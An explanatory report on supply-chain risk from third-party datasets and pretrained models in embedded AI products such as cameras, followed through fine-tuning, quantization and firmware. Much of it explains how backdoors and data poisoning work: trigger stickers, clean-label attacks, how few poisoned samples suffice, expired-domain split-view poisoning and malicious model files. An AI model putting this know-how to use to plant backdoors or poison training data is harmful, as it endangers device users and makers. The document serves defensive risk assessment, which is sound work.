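# Supply-chain risk from third-party training data and pretrained models in AI on embedded devices

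## What an embedded AI product takes from outside suppliers

An embedded device is a computer built into a product to do a particular job, such as the chip inside a security camera, a heart monitor or a pump's vibration sensor. Many of these products now run AI models, and their makers often start with a dataset that a university or company has published, or with a pretrained model, meaning one that someone else has already trained. Supply-chain risk is the chance that a fault in that dataset or model, accidental or deliberate, ends up in the product. "Upstream" refers to any supplier or stage that comes before the device maker's own work.

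The smallest devices run on microcontrollers, chips that hold a processor and its memory together. According to *Neural Network Quantization for Microcontrollers* (2025), these often have just hundreds of kilobytes of memory, run at 40 to 400 MHz and draw milliwatts of power. *Consolidating TinyML Lifecycle with Large Language Models* (2025) lists one widely used board, the Arduino Nano 33 BLE Sense, as having 256 KB of working memory and 1 MB of flash storage. Many microcontrollers also lack hardware for floating-point arithmetic, according to *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (2025), so they need models that work in whole numbers.

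Cameras tend to need something bigger. The chip maker STMicroelectronics sells a microcontroller with 4.2 MB of working memory and a built-in accelerator for neural networks. *ST Yolo X quantized*, a person detector from the same company, takes up about 0.9 MB of storage and 2.7 MB of working memory on this chip, and processes a 416 by 416 pixel picture in 21 milliseconds. On a chip without the accelerator, the same network takes 1.8 seconds. Shrinking the picture to 192 by 192 pixels cuts that to 0.36 seconds, but average precision, a standard score for object detection, falls from about 55% to 38%.

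A large model in a data centre would avoid these limits, but the device would then need a connection. Darvishi (2026), in *Embedded Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Edge Devices*, lists the reasons for keeping the model on the device: the device can react at once, keep private data local, save the energy needed to transmit data and work offline.

A maker doesn't strictly have to borrow data or models. Darvishi describes a gesture recogniser that reduces 375 accelerometer readings to 33 numbers and classifies them with a small network, which a competent team could probably train on its own recordings. Image models are harder to train in-house, mostly because of the data they need. In *Wake Vision*, Banbury, Njor and colleagues (2024) paid $7,000 to have people relabel about 70,000 images, and they estimate that labelling a training set of six million would cost $600,000. They also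 found that borrowing helps even tiny models. Pretraining on a large, messy set and then training further on a smaller, cleaner one gave 85.7% accuracy at spotting people, compared with 84.9% for the clean set alone and 80.8% for the messy one.

Chip and camera makers have also already done much of the work of fitting models to embedded devices. STMicroelectronics' *STM32 model zoo v4.0 (online)* offers 12 families of object detectors. *Develop your own deep learning application*, a guide from the camera maker Axis, directs developers to a similar collection of pretrained models and training scripts.

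### One model, from pictures to firmware

The running example is an invented camera maker that downloads a public image model, which its developer trained on a public set of one million images. The maker fine-tunes the model, which means training it further for a particular task, on 50,000 of its own pictures. It then quantizes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs, to 8 bits, so that each takes up one byte instead of four. It ships the result as a person detector in 200,000 cameras. The maker collected about one in 21 of the images that shaped the detector. The other million affected the detector only through the weights of the downloaded model.

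| Stage | Who controls it | What comes out, in the camera example |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and labelling data | The dataset publisher, and whoever took and labelled the pictures | One million public images with labels |
| Pretraining | The model developer | The public image model |
| Fine-tuning | The camera maker, often with a supplier's scripts | The source model: a person detector at full precision |
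| Quantization | The camera maker with a supplier's converter, or the compiler | The detector in 8-bit numbers |
| Compilation | The camera maker, with a compiler from the chip's supplier | The device build: the file that runs on the camera |
| Packaging into firmware | The camera maker | Software for 200,000 cameras |

Each row omits further suppliers. Banbury and colleagues derived Wake Vision, for instance, from Open Images, an older public collection, so a developer who trains on Wake Vision depends on both.

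During pretraining, the developer chooses the data and training code and decides which weights to publish. How much those weights change afterward depends on how the camera maker fine-tunes them. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) explains that the early layers of an image network detect generic shapes that are useful for many tasks, so a user can either make small adjustments to the whole network or retrain only the last few layers. If the camera maker retrains only the last few layers, most of the upstream weights pass into its source model unchanged.

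The stages a maker carries out itself also depend on outside software. STMicroelectronics' *How to deploy Ultralytics YOLO models to STM32N6* describes one such chain. The developer trains a YOLO detector with STMicroelectronics' modified copy of the Ultralytics training software, exports it to the ONNX exchange format, quantizes it with STMicroelectronics' tools and loads it onto the board.

Axis' *Quantization* explains that many cameras can run only quantized models because their accelerators handle only integers. The usual method converts the weights after training and uses a small sample of training pictures, typically about 100, to set the numerical ranges. On two of the chips that Axis covers, the product maker supplies a full-precision model and the compiler quantizes it automatically, so the maker does not choose the numbers in the resulting file.

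Compilation then converts the network to run on one particular accelerator. The steps differ from chip to chip. Axis' *Deep Learning Processing Unit (DLPU) model conversion* describes a process for one chip that uses the compiler for Edge TPU, the accelerator design that chip is based on. A maker with several camera lines can easily end up with several device builds from one source model.

Finally, the maker packages the device build with the program that captures pictures and acts on the model's output. Darvishi rightly counts the decision rule as part of the model's specification. The network produces scores, and the rule determines whether a score of 0.6 for "person" raises an alarm, perhaps by requiring agreement across several frames. Two cameras with the same weights can therefore behave quite differently if their rules differ.

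### Backdoors, and why an accuracy test misses them

Data poisoning means deliberately altering training data to change how the resulting model behaves. A crude attack only makes the model perform worse, while a more careful one plants a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chooses. This condition, called the trigger, is usually a visual pattern for an image model.

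In the classic demonstration, Gu and colleagues built a street-sign detector that classified stop signs as speed-limit signs when a particular sticker was present. Training it to respond to a trigger such as a yellow sticky note reduced its accuracy on ordinary images by less than 1%. After they retrained the American detector to recognise Swedish signs, the trigger still reduced its accuracy by 25% on average. In the camera example, the equivalent would be a pattern on a jacket that makes the detector report an empty scene.

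A backdoor has to meet two conditions at once. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for a picture and $y$ for the correct answer. Let $\tau(x)$ be the same picture with the trigger added, and $y_t$ the answer the attacker wants. Then, adapting the formulas that Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, use:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr\big[f(x) = y\big] \ge a^*$$

$$\text{attack success rate} = \Pr\big[f(\tau(x)) = y_t \;\big|\; y \ne y_t\big] \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

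Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without a trigger that the model handles correctly. The threshold $a^*$, from Gu and colleagues, is the lowest accuracy the user will accept. Pandey and Ye set the threshold at $1-\epsilon_c$ instead, with $\epsilon_c$ typically below 0.05, but even a model without a backdoor may not reach that on a hard task. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs for which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer, and $\epsilon$ is a small allowance for failures.

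Pandey and Ye's version omits the restriction to $y \ne y_t$, but the restriction matters a good deal for a detector with only two answers. Suppose half the test pictures show a person, the attacker wants the answer "no person", and a model with no backdoor is right 95% of the time on both halves. If the tester adds a trigger that has no effect on this model, it still answers "no person" on about half of all the pictures, because half of them show no one. A tester who counted every picture would report a 50% attack success rate, even though the model has no backdoor. Counting only the pictures that contain people gives 5%, which is the model's normal error rate.

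An ordinary accuracy test measures the first probability by comparing the model's answers on held-out pictures with the labels. It does not measure the second, because the test set contains no triggered pictures and the maker does not know what $\tau$ is. A few triggered pictures included by chance would hardly help. Ten of them in a test set of 5,000 could lower the score by at most 0.2 percentage points, which is less than the ordinary sampling error of about 0.3 points for a set that size at 94% accuracy.

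The effect shows up even in very simple models. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) trained three basic classifiers on 8,000 small images of handwritten digits and, separately, on 8,000 of clothing. They added a small visible mark to 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images and relabelled those images as the target class. On digits, logistic regression was 90.05% accurate after clean training and 90.10% accurate with 5% of the images poisoned, but the mark made the poisoned model predict the target class 98.6% of the time. Across all settings, the attack succeeded 96.7% to 100% of the time, and accuracy on clean images fell by at most 3.3 percentage points.

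Another experiment assigned wrong labels at random, without a trigger. With 20% of labels wrong, logistic regression lost seven points of accuracy on digits, which most testers would notice, but a random forest lost less than one point. So a good accuracy score does not rule out clumsy tampering either. These are toy experiments with one random seed and no neural networks, so the exact percentages should not be applied to a camera.

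### Four kinds of upstream fault

Third-party data and pretrained models can have problems other than backdoors. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries, treats low-quality data, poisoned data, altered models and malicious code in model files as separate risks. This separation is useful because a check for one can miss the others.

Outside datasets can contain honest labeling mistakes. Banbury and colleagues estimate that 7.8% of the labels are wrong in Visual Wake Words, the previous standard dataset for person detection on microcontrollers. Their own dataset inherits mistakes from Open Images, where software proposed the initial labels and people later checked many of them. If the software missed a person, anyone was unlikely to add the label later. Wrong labels reduce accuracy more in small models than in large ones. When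 Banbury and colleagues raised the share of wrong training labels from 6.8% to 15%, their smallest model lost 1.3% accuracy and their largest lost 0.5%.

The maker can catch many accidental errors by testing, provided its test pictures are correctly labeled and resemble what the cameras will record. It should measure accuracy separately for each class because, as Darvishi points out, a classifier that always gives the most common answer can score well and miss every event that matters. A camera facing a usually empty yard is a clear example.

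Poisoned data is training data that somebody has changed on purpose, possibly without the model developer's knowledge. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes poisoning that degrades the whole model, which usually shows up in standard performance metrics, from targeted and backdoor poisoning, which affects only a small set of inputs. Checking the labels may not expose the tampering. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, describes "clean-label" attacks in which every altered picture keeps its correct label.

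Weights can be altered without any bad data. A dishonest developer can train the fault in, or someone who gains control of the download can replace a good model with a changed one. The million public images might then be clean, so inspecting them would not reveal the fault. Abad and colleagues also count malicious training code as a way to plant a backdoor. The camera maker never receives that code, only the faulty weights it produces.

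Malicious code in a model file is a more conventional computer attack. Some file formats can store code alongside the weights, and that code runs when somebody loads the file. It is therefore likely to compromise an engineer's workstation or a build server first, while the model may still detect people correctly. An intruder on the build server can then change the firmware, so the cameras can be compromised even if converting the model to another format removed the malicious code. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends formats that hold no executable content, and says they rarely have significant downsides.

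### Why nobody can review weights like source code

Security teams can check a suspicious program for malicious code by scanning it or reading it line by line. NIST says that scanning model files helps with some supply-chain risks, but that finding faults introduced by model poisoning requires new approaches.

The difficulty lies in what weights are. Each layer of a basic neural network takes the numbers $a_{i-1}$ from the layer before and computes

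$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

where $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned numbers and $\phi$ is a fixed function, the same for every input. STMicroelectronics' person detector holds roughly 900,000 such numbers. In source code, a rule that treats a certain sticker as a speed limit would need a condition somewhere, and a reviewer could find it and ask why it is there. A weight of −37 in the twelfth layer has no name or comment, and its effect depends on all the numbers around it.

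In a thought experiment by Gu and colleagues, the simplest backdoor is a second network, placed beside the first, that detects the trigger and overrides the answer. Anyone who looked at the model's layout would see it. But the user normally specifies the layout, so the attacker has to build the trigger detector into the weights of the expected network. The backdoored file then has the same layers and the same size as a clean one.

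Researchers are working on ways to trace what parts of a network do, and NIST lists this among the proposed methods for finding backdoors. NIST also advises designers to treat a model as an untrusted component and limit the harm its outputs can cause. For the camera maker, that could mean never letting a "no person" result switch off an alarm by itself.

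## Tracing dependencies and estimating how many devices one change reaches

A dependency graph records what went into a product. Each dataset, model, tool and file is a node, with an arrow to everything made with it. The camera maker should draw the graph backwards from the device build, because that is the file the 200,000 cameras run.

For each node, the maker asks what went into producing it. A device build, for example, needs the source model, the converter and compiler, and the sample pictures used for quantization. The maker then asks the same question about each of these, back to the oldest dataset it can find. When a supplier can't or won't answer, the maker should keep the node and mark it unknown, because leaving it out makes the product look simpler than it is.

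The device build is little help in tracing dependencies. *THEMIS* (2025), which covers models in TensorFlow Lite, Google's format for phones and small devices, describes three ways a developer can produce such a file: train a model from scratch, fine-tune a public one, or use a public one as it is. All three end in the same converter, and the finished file does not convert back into the original model. The dependency graph therefore relies mostly on records, which can be missing or false.

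A model's lineage is also rarely a simple family tree. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the links between public models into fine-tuning, quantization, adapters (small trainable parts added to an otherwise unchanged model) and merging (combining the weights of several models without further training). A merged model has several parents, and a fault could come from any of them.

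Two products can depend on the same dataset even if their models share no weights. *Edge AI Software Supply Chain Visibility* (Tzoumas, 2026), a white paper from a company that fits models to edge hardware, traces the ancestry of OWLv2, a Google model that finds objects from a text description. Google built OWLv2 on CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on roughly 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, and trained the detection part on collections that include Open Images. Wake Vision is derived from Open Images, so a maker who uses OWLv2 in one product and a model trained on Wake Vision in another depends on Open Images for both.

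Tools such as compilers and runtime libraries also belong in the dependency graph because they bring their own dependencies. Tzoumas reports that engineers can mostly see the direct contents of a device's software package but lose track of what those contents depend on.

### Modules that arrive with a model inside

Some models come inside a module that the maker buys from a supplier. Suppose the camera maker also sells a doorbell and buys the doorbell's face recognition as a finished software library. The maker gets a function to call, and possibly an encrypted file, but the supplier doesn't tell it which model the library contains.

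Many phone apps can depend on models from the same few suppliers. *Automation Slicing and Testing for in-App Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports 3,845 models in about 15,000 popular apps, but only 800 of the models were unique. Among the unique models in private formats, 74.8% used frameworks from two suppliers, SenseTime and Volcengine, and most did similar jobs, such as finding faces or body positions. One reason there were so many of these similar models was that apps contained different versions of the same supplier's software kit, and the models changed between versions. An app developer who updates such a kit may replace the model without realising it.

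Encryption can also hide the fact that apps share models. For *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), researchers ran apps with protected models and extracted the decrypted models from memory. They found only 18 unique models across 347 apps, which made up 43% of the apps with protected models. The developers could not have discovered this sharing from their own encrypted files.

The doorbell maker can still draw the module as a closed node, labeled with its supplier, version and cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does). It should then ask the supplier which pretrained model and datasets the module came from, whether other customers get the same weights, and whether the supplier will give notice before changing them. If the supplier refuses to answer, it is safest to assume in a worst-case estimate that the module shares an ancestor with the maker's other products.

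### Ranking the nodes

Once the graph exists, the maker can work out how many devices each node reaches. Let $D(v)$ be the set of products that a chain of arrows connects to node $v$, and $n_p$ the number of devices in use for product $p$. The reach of the node is

$$R(v) = \sum_{p \in D(v)} n_p$$

Reach treats every device alike, so a second score should account for harm:

$$H(v) = \sum_{p \in D(v)} n_p \, q_{v,p} \, h_p$$

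Here $h_p$ is the harm when one device of product type $p$ fails, and $q_{v,p}$ is the chance that a fault at $v$ still has its effect when it reaches that product. The maker will rarely know $q_{v,p}$ and can set it to 1 for a first estimate.

Suppose the camera maker has three products: 200,000 yard cameras, 3,000 factory cameras that stop a press when a hand comes near, and 60,000 doorbells. Both kinds of camera run models derived from the public image model, while the doorbells use the bought-in face module. The maker assigns a harm score of 1 to missing a person in a yard, 2 to wrongly recognising a face at a door, and 100 to missing a hand in a press.

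| Node | Devices reached | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Public image model | 203,000 | 500,000 |
| Training pictures for the yard camera | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Face module | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Training pictures for the press camera | 3,000 | 300,000 |

The press pictures rank last by reach and second by harm. Their second place depends heavily on the invented weight of 100. With a weight of 50, they would score 150,000 and drop behind the yard pictures, while the public image model would stay first. It makes sense to try several weights and focus checks on the nodes that stay near the top.

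These scores leave out how likely each node is to go wrong. A maker with real evidence of that probability can multiply the score by it, but a guess may hide a dangerous node by giving it a low score.

### How many products share a model

The most direct counts come from phones, because researchers can download apps and unpack them. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, collected 62,822 Android apps in image-related categories and found 267 TensorFlow Lite models in 101 of them. To compare two models, they wrote each one out as a list of layers and looked for the longest sequence of matching layers in the same order:

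$$\text{structural similarity} = \frac{2L_{\text{match}}}{L_{\text{total}}}$$

$L_{\text{match}}$ is the length of that sequence and $L_{\text{total}}$ is the total number of layers in the two models. Two 30-layer models with 27 matching layers would score $54/60$, or 90%. For pairs that scored at least 80%, the researchers also checked whether the weights were the same.

Of the 267 models, 182 were identical copies from Google's Mobile Vision framework. The researchers compared the other 85 with 91 public pretrained models on TensorFlow Hub, Google's model collection. The paper's results section counts 43 of the 85 (50.59%) as more than 80% structurally similar to a public model, but its conclusion gives 61.18%. The higher figure equals 52 of 85, which is the number of remaining models that resembled other models in the apps, so the conclusion probably reports the wrong comparison. The lower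 figure seems safer to use. Similar structure doesn't prove that two models share weights, and only six of the 43 had more than 95% of their parameters in common with the public model.

Other studies from the same period also found a lot of copying. *Smart at what cost?* (2021) used checksums, another kind of file fingerprint, and found 318 unique models, or 19.1% of the total. A further 4.2% of models differed in at most three layers. *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (2023) matched 332 of 1,883 iOS models to Android models. In 62 of those pairs, the models had the same structure and weights but different file formats, so a plain checksum would have missed them.

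The iPhone study also shows that an app does not always use the same models on both systems. Of the 334 apps available on both, 125 used completely different models on each, and only 22 used exactly the same set. Developers sometimes end up with different models just because the platforms differ.

In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,137 model files from Apple's systems for phones, tablets, computers and television boxes. All 22 of the tablet's models in one standard format were byte-identical to the phone's. Of 100 compiled models on the television box, 51 were byte-identical to copies in the other firmware and another 33 had identical metadata. The researchers also attacked an SMS filter model that appears in several of these systems. When the attack involved no randomness, the copies gave exactly the same wrong outputs.

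Apple was distributing its own models, so this example provides little evidence about third-party suppliers, but it does show how one change can affect more than one product line. None of these counts covers cameras, pumps or heart monitors, and the phone percentages may not apply to those devices.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

Further upstream, *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) traced dependencies on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. The study started with 3,859 applications there. Those that named their models led to 2,975 models, and a program then followed the recorded fine-tuning links in both directions, which brought the total to 109,211. Of these, 98,436 (90.1%) traced back to 161 base models, meaning pretrained models that others had built on.

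That 90.1% probably overstates how concentrated the whole site is, because the program included an entire family once it found one member, but included a model without relatives only if an application named it. Ma and colleagues also found only 68 links between the 2,406 datasets, which they attribute to poor documentation. A dependency graph that shows few links between datasets may therefore be missing some that were never documented.

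Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, avoided that selection problem by taking all 1.86 million models then on the site and reading the parents listed in their metadata. They counted 191,072 pairs of a parent and a fine-tuned child, and about 119.8 million pairs of siblings with the same parent. The average fine-tuned model therefore has about 1,250 siblings, although a few very large families raise that average. Chains of grandparent, parent and child were much rarer, at 40,922. IBM's Granite 3.1 family, a small example, has 147 models. Its base model has 18 direct children, only two of which have descendants of their own.

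So a fault in a popular base model would usually have to persist through only one or two rounds of fine-tuning to reach most of the family. This is worse for the camera maker than a long chain, where repeated retraining could gradually remove the fault.

By February 2026 the site had 2,556,240 models, according to Wei and colleagues, but only 750,495 of them, or 29%, had a usable record of derivation. In the network they built from these records, 43.70% of the models belonged to a single connected group. A change to one model in the group would not necessarily reach all the others. Merging models from two unrelated families puts both families in the same group, but changes don't pass from the merged model back to its parents.

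None of this gives the number of installed devices. The camera maker might download a base model once and ship its descendant in 200,000 cameras without publishing it. Hugging Face would then show one download and no derived models. Another base model might have thousands of public descendants that nobody runs. The most popular models are also often not the kind that runs on embedded devices. In the sample Ma and colleagues collected, the model used by the most applications was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator.

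Download figures can also overstate how much a model is used. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's full download history from June 2020 to August 2025. It counts at most one download per user per day, but old models still looked too popular because automatic software kept fetching them. For example, one program for running language models downloads a small older model for its routine tests, though hardly anyone uses that model. The paper also describes a growing layer of intermediaries who quantize or repackage other developers' models. A device maker who downloads from one of them has another supplier to add to the graph.

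The maker's sales records and its suppliers' licence counts are the better sources for the number of installed devices. A module supplier may be the only company that knows how many products contain its model, and it may consider that number confidential.

### The arithmetic of a shared base

Suppose 20 products, with 200,000 devices each, all use the same base model, and there is a 0.1% chance that this base is compromised. The expected number of compromised devices is

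$$0.001 \times 4{,}000{,}000 = 4{,}000$$

If each product instead has its own base, with the same 0.1% chance and no connection between them, the expected number is still $20 \times 0.001 \times 200{,}000 = 4{,}000$, so sharing a base doesn't change the average.

What it changes is how the failures arrive. With one base, there is a 99.9% chance that nothing happens and a 0.1% chance that all four million devices are compromised together. With 20 independent bases, the chance that at least one product is compromised is

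$$1 - 0.999^{20} \approx 1.98\%$$

A compromise of at least one product is therefore about 20 times more likely, but it nearly always affects only 200,000 devices. The chance that two or more products are compromised is about 0.019%, and the chance that all 20 are is $10^{-60}$.

| | One shared base | Twenty independent bases |
|---|---|---|
| Expected compromised devices | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Chance of any compromise | 0.1% | 1.98% |
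| Chance that all four million are compromised | 0.1% | practically zero |
| Standard deviation, in devices | about 126,000 | about 28,000 |

Which arrangement is better depends on how the damage grows. If every compromised device costs the same to fix, the expected costs are equal. If each incident also needs its own investigation, the shared base is cheaper, because incidents are 20 times rarer. But four million failures at once could easily be more than 20 times as bad as 200,000, because there may be too few replacement parts or engineers, and customers would have no unaffected product to switch to. If damage grew with the square of the number of products affected, the shared base would have about 20 times the expected damage.

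Real bases are rarely fully independent, and shared dependencies make it much more likely that every device is compromised at once. Suppose there is a 0.01% chance that a dataset used by all 20 bases compromises all of them, and each base also has a 0.09% chance of compromise from its own causes. The expected number of compromised devices is still about 4,000, but the chance of losing all four million is now at least 0.01%. It is therefore important to trace the datasets and tools behind each base before calling two products independent.

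The 0.1% chance of compromise is also invented, and sharing a base model might change it. A base inside four million devices is a more attractive target than one inside 200,000. But 20 makers together could pay for much better checks on one model than each could afford alone. If those checks halved the chance of compromise, the expected number of devices would fall to 2,000, though the worst case would be just as large.

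### Whether the fault survives the trip

The calculation so far counts every device downstream of a compromised base as compromised, but the fault may not survive in the final product. That depends largely on how much of the base the product maker keeps.

In *Smart App Attack*, Huang and Chen (2022) took MobileNetV2, a popular small image network, and froze every layer except the new classifier layers, so further training left the frozen weights unchanged. The resulting model shared about 98.7% of its layers, including their weights, with the public model.

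There is some evidence that fine-tuned models inherit weaknesses from the models they are based on. Huang and colleagues took ten fine-tuned models from Android apps, found the most similar public model for each, and used it to design small changes to images meant to fool the app. These changes worked 23% of the time on average, compared with 7% when they were designed using a randomly chosen public model. The success rate was 57% for a skin-cancer model that shared 98.46% of its parameters with its base model, and 4% for a fruit checker that shared 29.79%. Across the ten models, the correlation between similarity and success was 0.93.

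That test used only ten pictures per model, and the relation was uneven. A model with 48% similarity was about as easy to fool as one with 75%. The attacks also exploited ordinary weaknesses of clean models, not backdoors. The results support the idea that a product inherits more of a pretrained model's weaknesses when it keeps more of that model, but they don't measure how often backdoors survive. In Gu and colleagues' Swedish sign detector, a trigger still did damage after retraining, so a little fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor.

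Heavy retraining on clean data is more likely to remove a fault, because it can change the weights the fault relies on. Changing the model's task may also disable the fault. If a backdoor works by raising the score for "speed limit" in the final layer, and the camera maker replaces that layer, the backdoor no longer has that score to raise. But a backdoor that disturbs the general features in earlier layers could still cause errors in the new task, perhaps ones the attacker didn't plan.

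The sensor also affects which triggers work. A colour trigger probably won't work on a camera that films in infrared at night, and a small trigger can disappear at a distance. A camera with a 90-degree view covers a width of ten metres at a distance of five metres. If the model receives an image 192 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 5 cm, so a 7.6 cm sticky note is about one and a half pixels wide. At half a metre, the same note is about 15 pixels wide, which could be enough. An attacker who knows the camera can also choose a large, high-contrast pattern, so the maker shouldn't treat poor resolution as a defence.

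A fault in a pretrained model is most likely to carry over to a device when the maker uses the weights unchanged. Freezing layers also makes a fault more likely to persist, as does using the model for a task close to the original one, because the maker then has less reason to retrain. Automatic updates to a purchased module can quickly spread a bad change to every customer. The effect of quantization is harder to predict, and only testing the device build itself can reveal it.

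### Is it worth using more than one base?

Using several base models limits how many devices one bad model can affect. This matters most for products that are meant to back each other up. If a factory installs two makes of camera so that one will catch what the other misses, it gains much less when both detectors are derived from the same weights.

A second base model mostly adds testing and maintenance work. A maker with one base model and three kinds of chip has three device builds to test. A second one on every chip raises that to six, and each build needs its own accuracy tests, quantization settings and alarm thresholds. Every later correction to the training pictures means retraining two models and retesting six builds.

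Results from one device don't reliably carry over to another. *Mobile AI Factory* (2026) reports measurements on four Android phones across 364 combinations of model, quantization, runtime and processor setting. The best combination differed between phones and between models. These were language models, far larger than a camera's person detector, but the number of combinations to test also multiplies for a camera maker that uses several accelerators.

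Small teams often can't keep up model testing. *Less Is More* (2026) follows one mobile app whose developers listed seven language models, ran three and shipped two. They dropped the other four on the day they listed them, because each download would have taken 10 to 30 minutes and they might have discarded the model within hours. A one-megabyte person detector downloads quickly, but someone still has to collect the test pictures and investigate the failures.

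A second base model may also perform worse. If it misses one more person in every hundred, customers live with those misses every day, for the sake of protection against something that may never happen. That protection also depends on how independent the two models are, since models with different names may have been trained on the same poisoned dataset.

A camera could also run two different models and raise the alarm if either one detects a person. An attacker who wants to hide somebody would then have to fool both. If the models have independent bases, each with a 0.1% chance of being compromised, the chance that both are compromised is one in a million. However, a second model would cause more false alarms, since either model can trigger one, and would take up scarce room on the chip. Two detectors like the STMicroelectronics one described earlier would need about 5.4 MB of working memory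 to run side by side, and the chip has 4.2 MB. They could take turns, at about 42 milliseconds per picture instead of 21, but a cheaper chip without an accelerator would be far too slow.

For the camera maker in the example, a second base in all 200,000 yard cameras looks hard to justify. It seems easier to justify for the 3,000 press cameras, because a failure there can injure someone and the extra testing covers only one product. For the yard cameras, the maker could keep a tested replacement from a different base ready. It would have to retest that model whenever the firmware changed, but it would not have to support two versions in the field. The replacement would not prevent the first failure, though, and it would help only if the maker could install it on cameras already on people's walls.

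## Checking third-party training data before using it

The camera maker depends on the million public images used to train the model it downloaded and on its own 50,000 pictures, which an outside firm may have labelled. The smaller set takes less work to check, and the maker knows that its detector was trained on those pictures. For the public set, it has to rely on the developer's statement that the model was trained on these images and no others.

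### How a few pictures can change a model

During training, the model's answer for each picture is compared with the label, and the weights move a little to reduce the error. A toy detector with a single layer shows why a few bad pictures can matter. It calculates the probability $p$ that a picture shows a person:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = w \cdot x + v\,t$$

Here $x$ stands for the picture's ordinary features and $w$ for their weights. The number $t$ is 1 if the picture contains a certain sticker and 0 if it doesn't, and $v$ is the weight on the sticker. Let $y$ be 1 if the label is "person" and 0 if it is "no person". With the usual error measure, the push on $v$ from one picture is proportional to

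$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v} = (p - y)\,t$$

Suppose an attacker adds a picture of a person wearing the sticker and labels it "no person". If the half-trained model assigns a 99% probability to "person", the push is 0.99, close to its maximum, and $v$ drops. A clean picture has $t = 0$, so it doesn't move $v$, and no number of clean pictures can reverse the drop. After enough poisoned pictures, the sticker outweighs everything else in the scene.

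A real network has no separate weight for a sticker, so clean pictures interfere somewhat with what it learns about the sticker. But relying on the sticker is still the easiest way to fit the odd labels, and networks tend to learn it.

A reviewer can catch this kind of poisoning without noticing the sticker, because the picture plainly shows a person and the label is wrong. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker puts the sticker only on pictures of yards that really are empty. The reviewer sees an empty yard with the correct label, but the model learns to connect the sticker with "no person". Each picture has less effect, though, because the model already finds it easy to classify. If the model already gives a 1% chance of a person, the push on $v$ is only 0.01, about a hundredth of what it was before. Clean-label attacks therefore need many more pictures, or small distortions that make the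 yard itself harder for the model to recognise, so that it relies on the sticker.

### How many poisoned examples it takes

The best evidence on how many poisoned samples an attack needs comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters each. The training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. The attack succeeded if the finished model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

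The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. In fine-tuning too, the number of poisoned examples mostly determined whether the attack worked, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

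The toy detector behaves in much the same way because clean pictures never affect $v$. Souly and colleagues suggest another reason, that larger models offset the dilution by learning more from each example.

Mixing in more clean text barely helped in these experiments, although *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies, recommends adding clean data so that the model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples. Training on clean text after the poisoning did slowly weaken a second backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German, but the speed varied from run to run.

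It's unclear whether a near-constant number of poisoned examples would also be enough to attack camera and sensor models. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, or pieces of words, including hundreds of tokens of gibberish that the model learned from, while a poisoned picture gives a classifier only one wrong label. The smallest language model also had over 600 times as many parameters as STMicroelectronics' person detector. A text trigger is the same string every time, but a sticker looks different with distance, angle and light. A trigger in a vibration signal would be mixed with the machine's noise. These differences probably make an attack on a sensor model harder. But image models usually train on the same pictures many times, so each poisoned picture can affect the model more than once.

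At least one study has tested poisoning a very small share of a picture dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned pictures. They then trained a model on it to match pictures with text. The attack used no trigger because it aimed to make the model misjudge one chosen picture.

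| Experiment | Poisoned examples | Share of the data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and Abusaqer, handwritten digits | 400 pictures | 5% | Trigger works 98.6% of the time |
| Carlini and colleagues, wrong object | 1,000 pictures | 0.00025% | Works 60% of the time |
| Carlini and colleagues, wrongly flagged as indecent | 1,000 pictures | 0.00025% | Works over 90% of the time |
| Souly and colleagues, largest model | 250 documents | 0.00016% | Trigger works |

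Neither picture study tested whether the number of poisoned pictures an attack needs stays nearly constant as the clean data grows, because neither varied the amount of clean data while holding the number of poisoned pictures fixed. For a person detector trained on a million pictures, 100 poisoned ones might be plenty or far too few, so a low percentage shouldn't reassure the maker.

### Datasets that change after publication

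Many publishers of image datasets don't distribute the pictures themselves because of copyright, privacy and storage costs. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of web addresses with captions, and users download the pictures from the original sites. Those pictures can change after the list is published. If a domain on the list expires, an attacker can buy it and put any picture at the old address for users to download into their training sets. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because users download a different picture from the one the publisher saw.

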